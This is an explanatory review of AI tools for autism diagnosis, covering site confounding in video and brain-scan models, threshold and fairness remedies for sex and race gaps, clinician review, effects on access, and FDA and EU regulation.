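*Balancing Human and AI Features for Digital Autism Diagnostics from Home Videos* (Rasool, November 2026) tested how well software could do part of the raters' work. It used 100 videos from a game app, half of them of autistic children. Software estimated the child's facial expression in 1,000 frames. Human annotations replaced its output where its confidence was low or it produced no estimate.

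The model had an AUC of 0.54 with the software's estimates alone and 0.76 when people had annotated 59.7% of the frames. With 50 children in each group, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.43 to 0.65 and 0.67 to 0.85. The first interval includes 0.5, the AUC expected from chance, so the software-only model may not have detected autism at all.

Difficult recordings could explain this, since expressions are hard to read in a dark room or when a child faces away. But Rasool calls the findings exploratory and says they do not isolate the effect of the human annotations. The results also did not improve steadily as people annotated more frames. Comparing the same annotators with the software on clear and unclear frames would help show whether recording quality was the problem.

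### ASDchat and its 27 sites

*A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ASDchat, a screening model with more direct precautions against shortcuts. The researchers built it from a model that processes language and video, and trained it on recordings of 1,035 people aged 3 to 18 at 27 sites in China. Of these, 350 were autistic, 370 were typically developing and 315 had other conditions. Each recording shows 5 to 10 minutes of play and conversation with an adult.

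The software blacks out everything except the people and converts the video to greyscale, which removes most of the room. Chen and colleagues also added a component that predicts, from the model's internal features, whether a video came from the largest recruitment site. Training changes those features to make that site harder to recognise. But the component only separates the largest site from the rest, so it doesn't stop the model from telling the other 26 apart.

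A further step adjusts the sound, movement and conversation measurements by subtracting each site's average and dividing by its spread. This can also remove signs of autism. If every child at a site is autistic, the site's average includes both the effect of the room and the average effect of autism, and subtracting it removes both. Some of the 27 sites had only autistic or only typically developing children, which might help explain why sound alone had an AUC of only 0.59, compared with 0.95 for video.

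Chen and colleagues tested ASDchat on sites left out of its training. They combined these sites into six groups so that each included both autistic and typically developing children. The AUC averaged 0.961 and ranged from 0.926 to 0.991.

This is much better than a random split, because the model could not have memorised these places. But if a test group combines a special school where every child is autistic with an ordinary school where none is, a model could still do well by recognising what special schools have in common. Blacking out the background would hide the classroom, but not uniforms or the way a teacher behaves with the child.

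ASDchat's AUC was 0.953 for separating autistic from typically developing children, but 0.719 for separating autistic children from those with other developmental conditions. This difference is compatible with the model learning the recording site, because children with other conditions might attend the same kinds of place as autistic children. But they are also harder to distinguish from autistic children because their behaviour is more similar. Reporting results only for sites that had both autistic and typically developing children would help to separate the two explanations.

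The evidence by sex is also limited. The AUC for separating autistic from typically developing children was 0.956 for boys and 0.939 for girls, but only 68 of the autistic participants were girls, and the results for girls varied more between test sets.

### High AUC, lower accuracy

ASDchat's average accuracy at the held-out sites was 84.4%, which seems low for an AUC of 0.961. Much of the difference is probably due to how Chen and colleagues set the threshold. They used all the scores in the test group to set it so that the share of children flagged matched the share who were autistic in the training data, about 49%.

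Suppose a test group has 100 children, 36 of them autistic, and the model ranks every autistic child above every other child. The AUC is 1.0, but the rule still flags 49 children, so at least 13 are false positives. Accuracy can't exceed 87%, and the positive predictive value can't exceed 73%.

One of the six groups fits this pattern. Its positive predictive value was 69%, and the published figures imply a sensitivity of 94%. If the rule flagged 49% of the children in this group, about 36% of the whole group were autistic.

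At routine check-ups, where about 3% of children are autistic, the rule would flag nearly half of all children. It also adapts to each new group's scores, so the test cannot show what happens if a new camera raises every child's score. The AUC cannot show this either, because it measures only ranking. A clinic that assesses one child at a time needs a fixed threshold, which Chen and colleagues would have to test separately.

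### Brain scans reveal where they came from

The laboratories that collected the ABIDE brain scans used different scanners. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, measured how easily a simple classifier could identify the laboratory. Scores run from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), so the score for choosing among six laboratories can be compared fairly with the score for choosing between two diagnoses.

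The classifier scored about 0.95 for site, or about 96% accuracy averaged over the six sites, when it used the deepest features of a model trained on other brain scans. No score for age, sex or diagnosis exceeded 0.41. The classifier did just as well on site with features from a model with random weights, and with the original image after Rahbar had shrunk it to 12 × 12 × 12 points, far too coarse to show most of the brain's anatomy.

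Differences between the people at each site explained little of this. After Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis, the site scores kept at least 95% of their value. The site could also be identified from measurements of how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together, with a score of 0.81.

Being able to recognise a site does not by itself help a model predict autism. The site must also have an unusually high or low share of autistic people. *Personalized Federated Dictionary Learning for Modeling Heterogeneity in Multi-site fMRI Data* (2025) gives the numbers for four ABIDE sites, which show how well one could do by knowing only where each scan came from:

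| Site | Autistic | Not autistic | Best guess for everyone | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 73 | 94 | Not autistic | 94 of 167 |
| University of Michigan | 43 | 45 | Not autistic | 45 of 88 |
| UCLA | 37 | 26 | Autistic | 37 of 63 |
| University of Utah | 33 | 19 | Autistic | 33 of 52 |
| All four | 186 | 184 | | 209 of 370 (56%) |

Knowing only the site would therefore raise accuracy from 50% to about 56% in these data. This is a much weaker shortcut than the one suspected in the Korean study, because every site scanned both groups. But it could still make a small improvement in a model's accuracy misleading.

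### Correcting for the site

Researchers often try to remove site effects with a method called ComBat. It treats each brain measurement y as the sum of several parts:

y = α + βx + γ + δe

Here α is the overall average, and x is 1 for an autistic person and 0 for anyone else, so β is the average difference associated with autism. The site shifts the measurement by γ and stretches its spread by δ, and e is the remaining individual variation. ComBat estimates these values, then removes the shift and the stretching:

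corrected y = α + βx + (y − α − βx − γ) / δ

The formula includes the diagnosis so that the correction does not erase real effects of autism. But this can leak the diagnosis to a model that is supposed to predict it. If a site's measurements are twice as spread out as normal (δ = 2), the corrected value contains an extra βx/2 that comes from the person's diagnosis, not from the scan. Even if autism has no effect on a measurement, the estimate of β will rarely be exactly zero, and a model can combine many small leaks. A clinic also could not use this version on a new patient, because it would need to know the diagnosis first.

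*Coevolutionary balance of resting-state brain networks in autism* (2025) applied ComBat, with diagnosis included, to all 182 participants before training any model. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026) also included diagnosis when correcting 1,035 ABIDE scans, and it held out no site for testing. It labels its results exploratory because information may have leaked from the test data. A safer procedure would estimate the correction from the training participants only, then apply it to the test participants without using their diagnoses.

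Corrections can also fail because a trait such as age has different effects at different sites. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks*, show that a single correction for age leaves an error at each site equal to the difference between the actual and assumed age effects, multiplied by the age gap between the groups. Suppose the link between two brain regions strengthens by 0.02 a year at one site, but the shared correction assumes 0.01. If the autistic people there are three years older than the others, a false difference of 0.03 remains, which a model could learn to treat as a sign of autism.

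### Testing on a site the model has never seen

Leave-one-site-out testing trains a model on every site except one, tests it on the site left out, and repeats this for every site. This stops a model from gaining accuracy by learning which training sites had more autistic people. However, results for small sites can be very uncertain. *A Hybrid Spatial Statistical Learning Framework for Individualized Probability Estimation* (2026) uses ABIDE data from sites with between 8 and 172 participants. At the smallest site, one more mistake lowers accuracy by 12.5 percentage points.

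Wang and colleagues used this test for CORE, a model that estimates the effects of age, sex and head movement separately at each training site. For an unseen site, it combines these estimates, giving more weight to sites that agree with the others. It also searches for brain connections that differ between autistic and non-autistic people in the same direction across sites. It does not need the diagnosis of the person being assessed.

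CORE was more accurate than competing models on ABIDE and three other collections of brain scans, by up to 10.3% in relative terms, which would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 66%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their correction reduces the error at an unseen site but does not remove it.

Rahbar removed the features that revealed the site and found that this did not harm the classification of people but did harm the outlining of parts of the brain. This does not show that removing them improves accuracy at new sites. Leave-one-site-out testing cannot expose a shortcut that every site shares. If autistic children move more during scans at every site, a model that detects movement could pass the test at each one.

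Researchers can separate scanner effects from recruitment effects only by scanning the same people at several sites. Rahbar cites a study that did this and found that both effects were about as large as those of the psychiatric disorders studied. ABIDE has no such repeat scans, so researchers can correct only for the differences between participants that each laboratory recorded.

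## What reduces these failures, and do AI tools widen or narrow existing gaps?

Researchers have tried few remedies on autism tools, so much of the evidence comes from models for other conditions. The right remedy depends on the cause of the failure. For example, a new threshold can compensate for scores that run too low for girls, but it can't fix wrong diagnoses in the training data.

### Recruiting more children

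Including more children from a small group lets evaluators measure a model's errors in that group more precisely. It also gives the model more examples of how autism looks in that group, but it is uncertain whether these help. Lotfinia and colleagues trained the first stage of some chest X-ray models, which turns each image into a list of numbers, on equal numbers of images from each racial group. The median gap in false positive rates within hospitals was 9.6 percentage points for these models, compared with 8.9 for models trained on the ordinary mix. Even a first stage with random weights gave a gap of 9.3 points. However, this was only a partial test of balancing, because the second stage, which turns the numbers into a diagnosis, still learned from unbalanced data.

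*Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (Akhaddar, Plantinga and colleagues, 2026) used equal numbers of men and women with and without the disease, but in the larger datasets its models still performed better than chance only for women.

Where the extra children come from also matters. Recruiting 500 more autistic girls from the clinics that diagnosed the first 100 would mostly add the kind of girls those clinics already recognise as autistic. Studies that enrol children before anyone suspects autism, as the Baby Siblings Research Consortium does, can include the girls they miss. These studies cost far more, because specialists must assess many non-autistic children to find each autistic one.

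Some researchers have asked whether girls need a separate model. *Phenotypic differences between female and male individuals* analysed ADOS ratings from 1,057 autistic and 1,230 non-autistic people. Models for females needed considerably fewer of the ratings than models for males and performed about as well. The study therefore found no need for new diagnostic algorithms for females. But it included only about 190 autistic females, all already diagnosed, so it provides little evidence about those whom clinicians miss.

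### Reweighting the data

Reweighting makes each child from a small group count for more during training. In the earlier example of a model that could use only one sign of autism, training chose sign A, which identified 80% of 400 autistic boys and 50% of 100 autistic girls. Now let each girl count as four children:

- Sign A scores 80% × 400 + 50% × 400 = 520.
- Sign B scores 60% × 400 + 80% × 400 = 560.

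Training therefore switches to sign B. Sensitivity rises from 50% to 80% for girls but falls from 80% to 60% for boys, and the model finds 320 autistic children instead of 370. The weights also add no new information about girls, and if clinicians misdiagnosed one of them, that mistake now counts four times.

Real models can combine signs, so reweighting usually lowers their accuracy less than it would if they relied on one sign, but the gain in fairness is unpredictable. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, used an algorithm that repeatedly altered the weights on training examples and kept the best ones. Across eleven datasets, two of them medical, this could give better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than other ways of choosing weights, but how much it helped depended strongly on the fairness criterion.

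Reweighting can widen a gap between groups. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* tested it on four models that predict which patients will stop opioid addiction treatment early. The gap in false positive rates between younger and older patients shrank from 10.8 to 2.6 percentage points in one model and from 8.7 to 0.4 in another. It grew in the other two, from 5.3 to 7.5 points and from 4.4 to 7.4.

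*Ensemble Modeling of Multiple Physical Indicators to Dynamically Phenotype Autism Spectrum Disorder* tested fairness corrections on models of face and head movement that performed poorly for children aged 9 to 12. The corrections helped only marginally, and averaging the scores of several models worked better. The equalised-odds gap between the sexes was 8 percentage points with averaging, compared with 42 for the face and head models. This makes sense if the models make different mistakes, but the study had so few girls that chance could explain part of the improvement.

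### When a new threshold is enough

Using separate thresholds can close a gap completely if the model ranks people equally well within both groups but scores one group too low. In the earlier example, the tool scored every girl 8 points too low, so a shared threshold of 60 identified 84% of autistic boys but only 58% of autistic girls. Lowering the girls' threshold to 52 gives both sexes a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 93%.

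Comparing AUCs helps to identify such cases. The chest X-ray models' AUCs did not differ significantly by race within either hospital, so separate thresholds might remove much of the racial gap in false positives. However, the AUC differed significantly between age groups within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models, so many of them ranked patients less accurately in some age groups than in others. Those models need better data or a better design, because changing the threshold does not change how a model ranks patients.

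SenseToKnow's false alarms among Black toddlers may not be easy to fix either. If the app's scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that lowered the false alarm rate for Black toddlers from 46% to the white toddlers' 17% would also lower the app's sensitivity for them from 91% to about two-thirds. This is a very rough estimate from 39 children, but it suggests that the developers should check both kinds of error before they adjust the threshold.

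Separate thresholds for women and men have had mixed results in conditions other than autism. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a model detected 75% of the women and 89% of the men who had had a heart attack, and separate thresholds closed the gap. *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury* reported less success, even though its main model had nearly the same AUC for women (0.775) and men (0.767). Separate thresholds cut that model's equalised-odds gap from 38 percentage points to 16, but cut another model's only from 23 to 20.

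If the AUCs differ, separate thresholds can equalise sensitivity or specificity, but generally not both. Some software forces both to match by randomising some results in the group with the higher AUC. For example, the earlier model had an AUC of 0.92 for boys and 0.86 for girls. If it found 84% of autistic girls at a specificity of 69%, the software could match those figures for boys by ignoring the scores of about 22% of boys and flagging most of those boys at random. The tool would find no more autistic children of either sex, but it would wrongly flag 31% of non-autistic boys instead of 16%. Similarly, in the opioid study, changing the thresholds sometimes narrowed the gap between the two racial groups but raised false positive rates in both.

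### A threshold optimiser for autism

Nguyen and Islam (2026), in *Advancing Fairness and Explainability in AI for Autism Diagnosis*, applied a threshold optimiser to a model that uses behavioural and brain-imaging data. They report that it significantly reduced gender disparities without compromising accuracy. The abstract does not include the size of the reduction or who diagnosed the participants.

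The source of the diagnoses matters because an optimiser only makes a model agree equally well with the data's labels across groups. In the earlier example, where clinicians overlooked 30 of 100 autistic girls, an optimiser could make Tool B, the fairer tool, worse. Tool B appeared to have too many false positives among girls, so the optimiser could raise the threshold for girls, and the tool would then miss more autistic girls than boys. The optimiser would not change Tool A, which already met equalised odds because it reproduced the clinicians' omissions.

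Nguyen and Islam's accuracy result has the same limitation if the labels are biased. To show that the method helps autistic girls, researchers would need to test it against diagnoses by independent experts who assessed every child, including those the first clinicians had judged not to be autistic.

### Objections to thresholds set by sex or race

Separate thresholds for boys and girls mean that two children with the same score can get different results. If the thresholds were 60 for boys and 52 for girls, a score of 55 would flag a girl but not a boy. The boy's parents could reasonably call this unfair. But a shared threshold also treats children unequally if girls score lower than boys with the same autistic traits.

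Removing sex from the model does not avoid the problem. When the heart-screening researchers removed it, a gap of about 4 percentage points remained, and specificity fell more than with any other remedy they tried. The model could still infer some of the same information from age, general health and smoking. An autism tool could do the same from voice pitch or a child's interests.

Race is a harder case because the categories are broad. "Asian" covers families with different languages and different expectations about eye contact, and a child may belong to several groups. Adjusting for race can also disadvantage patients. Until 2021, a standard American formula for kidney function gave Black patients higher estimates than other patients with the same blood test result, which could delay their referral for a transplant. Kidney specialists then recommended removing race from the formula.

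US law makes it uncertain whether clinics can use diagnostic thresholds that differ by race or sex. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars federally funded health programmes from discriminating on either basis. A 2024 regulation under Section 1557 required clinics to look for decision tools that use such traits and to reduce the risk of discrimination. It did not ban those tools, so a clinic might defend a threshold meant to equalise missed diagnoses. But the clinic would need strong evidence that the threshold does so, and few autism studies could supply it.

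A threshold based on the actual cause of the gap is easier to defend. Developmental tests already compare children with others of the same age. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study that reduced a racial gap in missed X-ray findings, without using race, by setting a separate threshold for each angle at which the X-rays were taken. Developers of autism tools could similarly try separate thresholds for age, language or camera type.

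### Local thresholds and tests at new sites

A correction that works in one place may fail in another. Lotfinia and colleagues cite research in which models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new datasets. Testing a model at a site not represented in its training data shows whether that site needs a different threshold or should not use the tool at all, although testing doesn't repair the model.

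Setting a local threshold takes more data than most clinics have. To measure a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, a clinic needs about 60 autistic children. At routine check-ups, where about 3% of children are autistic, it would have to assess about 2,000 children fully. A clinic could more easily choose the threshold that gives the intended specificity, since non-autistic children are easy to find. This works only if the new setting shifts the scores of autistic and non-autistic children by the same amount.

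### Matched recordings and quality checks

Matched recording means recording autistic and non-autistic children in mixed order with the same equipment. This prevents some shortcuts, and a fair test of the retinal models would need it. Using several cameras for both groups is better than using only one, because a model trained on recordings from a single camera may fail with another. The main drawback is that researchers can't save time by taking non-autistic children's recordings from old hospital files or a nearby school.

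Most of the evidence for matching comes from unmatched data, such as the French voice recordings, in which even silence helped to classify the children. A direct test would train the same model on matched and unmatched recordings and compare the two versions at a new site.

Quality checks deal with bad recordings after they are made. If SenseToKnow had withheld results for the 18 neurotypical toddlers with low quality scores, most of whom it wrongly flagged, its specificity among the rest would have been 84% instead of 81%. Those 18 children would have needed another recording or an ordinary assessment.

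A quality check may withhold results from some groups more often than others. If the software tracks some children's faces poorly because of their skin tone or the lighting in their homes, the check would spare them false alarms but also leave more of them without a result. Developers should therefore report the share of results withheld in each group, and fix the face tracking if the shares differ.

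### Clinician review

Kaat and colleagues conclude from their Illinois test that a trained clinician must interpret the algorithm's result in the context of the whole assessment. Clinician review is good for catching false positives, because a flagged child normally gets a full assessment. It catches false negatives only if clinicians also look again at children the tool did not flag.

A middle band of scores makes this practical. In the Illinois test, using this band meant that only 2% of autistic toddlers received a "likely non-autistic" result. Washington and Wall similarly stress the need to handle uncertainty in young children, whose signs can be fleeting. However, this approach takes up specialists' time, which is already scarce.

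Clinician review also cannot correct a mistake that the clinician shares. If a model learned from clinicians who overlook talkative girls with good eye contact, a clinician who also overlooks them may agree with its negative result and become more confident in it. The perfect agreement in Sohl and colleagues' Canvas Dx study does not show that clinicians could catch the device's errors, because they saw its result first. A better test would have clinicians record a diagnosis before and after seeing the result, and would compare both diagnoses with an independent assessment.

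### The case that AI will narrow the gaps

David Happel, then chief executive of Cognoa, makes the optimistic case in MedCity News' *How AI can overcome gender bias in autism diagnosis and treatment*. He cites Rhode Island research that found girls were diagnosed, on average, a year and a half later than boys. He argues that AI can examine thousands of traits, including those more common in autistic girls, and that developers can build datasets that control for human bias. In his view, paediatricians would then diagnose most children, leaving specialists free for harder cases.

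In the journalist Kent's interview *Sharief Taraman*, Taraman, then Cognoa's chief medical officer, acknowledges that AI can magnify existing biases in health care. As safeguards, he names diverse training data, continued monitoring and using Canvas Dx, the company's device, to support doctors, not replace them. He also says that tests of the device found no differences between racial, economic or regional groups.

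The published results only partly support these arguments. Canvas Dx often gives no result, so many children still need a specialist. Its trial was too small to rule out large differences between groups, and the data from ordinary use do not include race.

### The case that AI will widen them

*What is the Point of Fairness?* (2019) argues that AI diagnostic tools can widen existing gaps. Developers train these tools on children who already have a diagnosis, and white boys are overrepresented among them. A tool may then lend apparent objectivity to the view that a child who behaves differently cannot be autistic, and so keep that child from getting help. This bias can affect more children than one clinician's bias would, because the same tool can be used in thousands of clinics.

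Whether AI tools widen or narrow gaps depends largely on why the present system misses a child. Suppose an autistic boy has obvious signs, but his family cannot get an appointment. A tool trained on other boys' diagnoses should detect his autism, and a paediatrician who uses it might diagnose him sooner. AI could narrow this kind of gap in access even if all its training labels came from existing clinics.

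Tool A flagged only 3 of the 30 autistic girls whom specialists had assessed and missed, despite its measured sensitivity of 90%. Families of such girls need to know a tool's sensitivity among children whom clinicians miss, which a standard accuracy study cannot measure.

Even an accurate tool can widen a gap if some families are less able to use it. Suppose two communities each have 100 autistic children, and doctors currently diagnose 60 early in the first community and 40 in the second. A new tool finds 80% of the remaining children whose families use it, and every child it finds is then diagnosed.

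| | First community | Second community | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Half of the remaining families use it in both | 76 | 64 | 12 |
| Half use it in the first, a fifth in the second | 76 | 50 | 26 |

The gap narrows only if uptake in the second community is more than two-thirds of uptake in the first. Taraman notes that an app that runs only on Apple devices would exclude many families who cannot afford one. The main Canvas Dx trial also required a smartphone and a working command of English. Canvas Dx and EarliPoint are only for children who already cause concern, so neither can reach a child whose signs nobody has noticed.

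### What a wrong result costs a child

The order that set the rules for autism diagnosis aids (Federal Register, 2022) lists the main harms of wrong results. A false negative can delay a child's diagnosis and treatment, and a false positive can lead to inappropriate treatment and delay the diagnosis of the child's actual condition.

A false negative may be worse than no result if it leads parents or doctors to stop investigating. A later assessment can undo some of this harm, but the child will still have missed years of early support.

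A false positive on a screening test usually leads only to an unnecessary assessment. But if a clinician accepts the result as a diagnosis, a child with a language disorder might spend months in the wrong therapy.

False positives can also lengthen waiting lists more for some groups than for others. If SenseToKnow's error rates held at routine check-ups, it would wrongly flag about 450 of every 1,000 Black toddlers and 170 of every 1,000 white toddlers. Clinics that serve mainly Black families would then have much longer waiting lists, so autistic Black children could wait longer even when the app flagged them correctly.

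### Evidence on access and waiting times

The accuracy studies of Canvas Dx, EarliPoint and SenseToKnow did not compare children assigned to a tool with children assigned to ordinary care, so they cannot show whether a tool leads to earlier diagnosis, or for whom. A stronger study would randomly assign clinics to use a tool or continue as usual, then follow every child for several years. It would record when children were diagnosed and when they began receiving support, broken down by sex, ethnicity, language and income, and would include children who received no result or never returned.

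The most relevant evidence comes from a programme that did not use AI. Kaat and colleagues cite a study that introduced autism screening for toddlers already receiving early intervention for developmental delays. The programme identified more autistic toddlers, with the largest increase among minoritised families, and so reduced disparities in diagnosis. This suggests that screening through a service families already use can narrow such gaps. It is unknown whether AI would add to that benefit.

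Another option is to train more people to diagnose autism. The Illinois data came from a project that gave 51 pairs of early-intervention therapists about 20 hours of training each to diagnose it by video call. Each pair then assessed about 14 children over 16 weeks. A fair trial would compare an AI tool with this kind of training programme as well as with the existing waiting list.

### What regulators require

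The FDA places autism diagnosis aids in class II, its middle risk category, and generally requires clearance before a company can sell one. Its 2022 order requires accuracy figures, though not by subgroup, and a label explaining how the maker chose the thresholds. The FDA could still ask for subgroup results when it reviews a device, but a company can meet the written rule without publishing them.

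A later device can get FDA clearance by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the FDA's public summary of the earlier device contains no subgroup results, outsiders have no baseline for checking whether the new one performs worse for girls or Black children.

FDA's 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that makers test and report performance in relevant subgroups. The draft is marked "not for implementation", and FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the lower-priority B-list for the year that ended in September 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, so a binding requirement for autism tools would need a change to the rule or a condition on an individual device.

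Two European Union laws apply to these tools. The Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence for a device's intended purpose and target groups, but it doesn't specifically require accuracy figures by sex or ethnicity. The AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI medical devices as high-risk if an outside body must assess them before sale, which generally includes software that informs a diagnosis. Makers of high-risk devices must check their data for bias and use data that represent the people and settings the device is intended for. Where appropriate, the instructions must also state how well the device performs for specific groups.

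As passed, the Act would apply these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as August 2028. Either way, the duties do not yet bind makers of autism tools as of December 2026.
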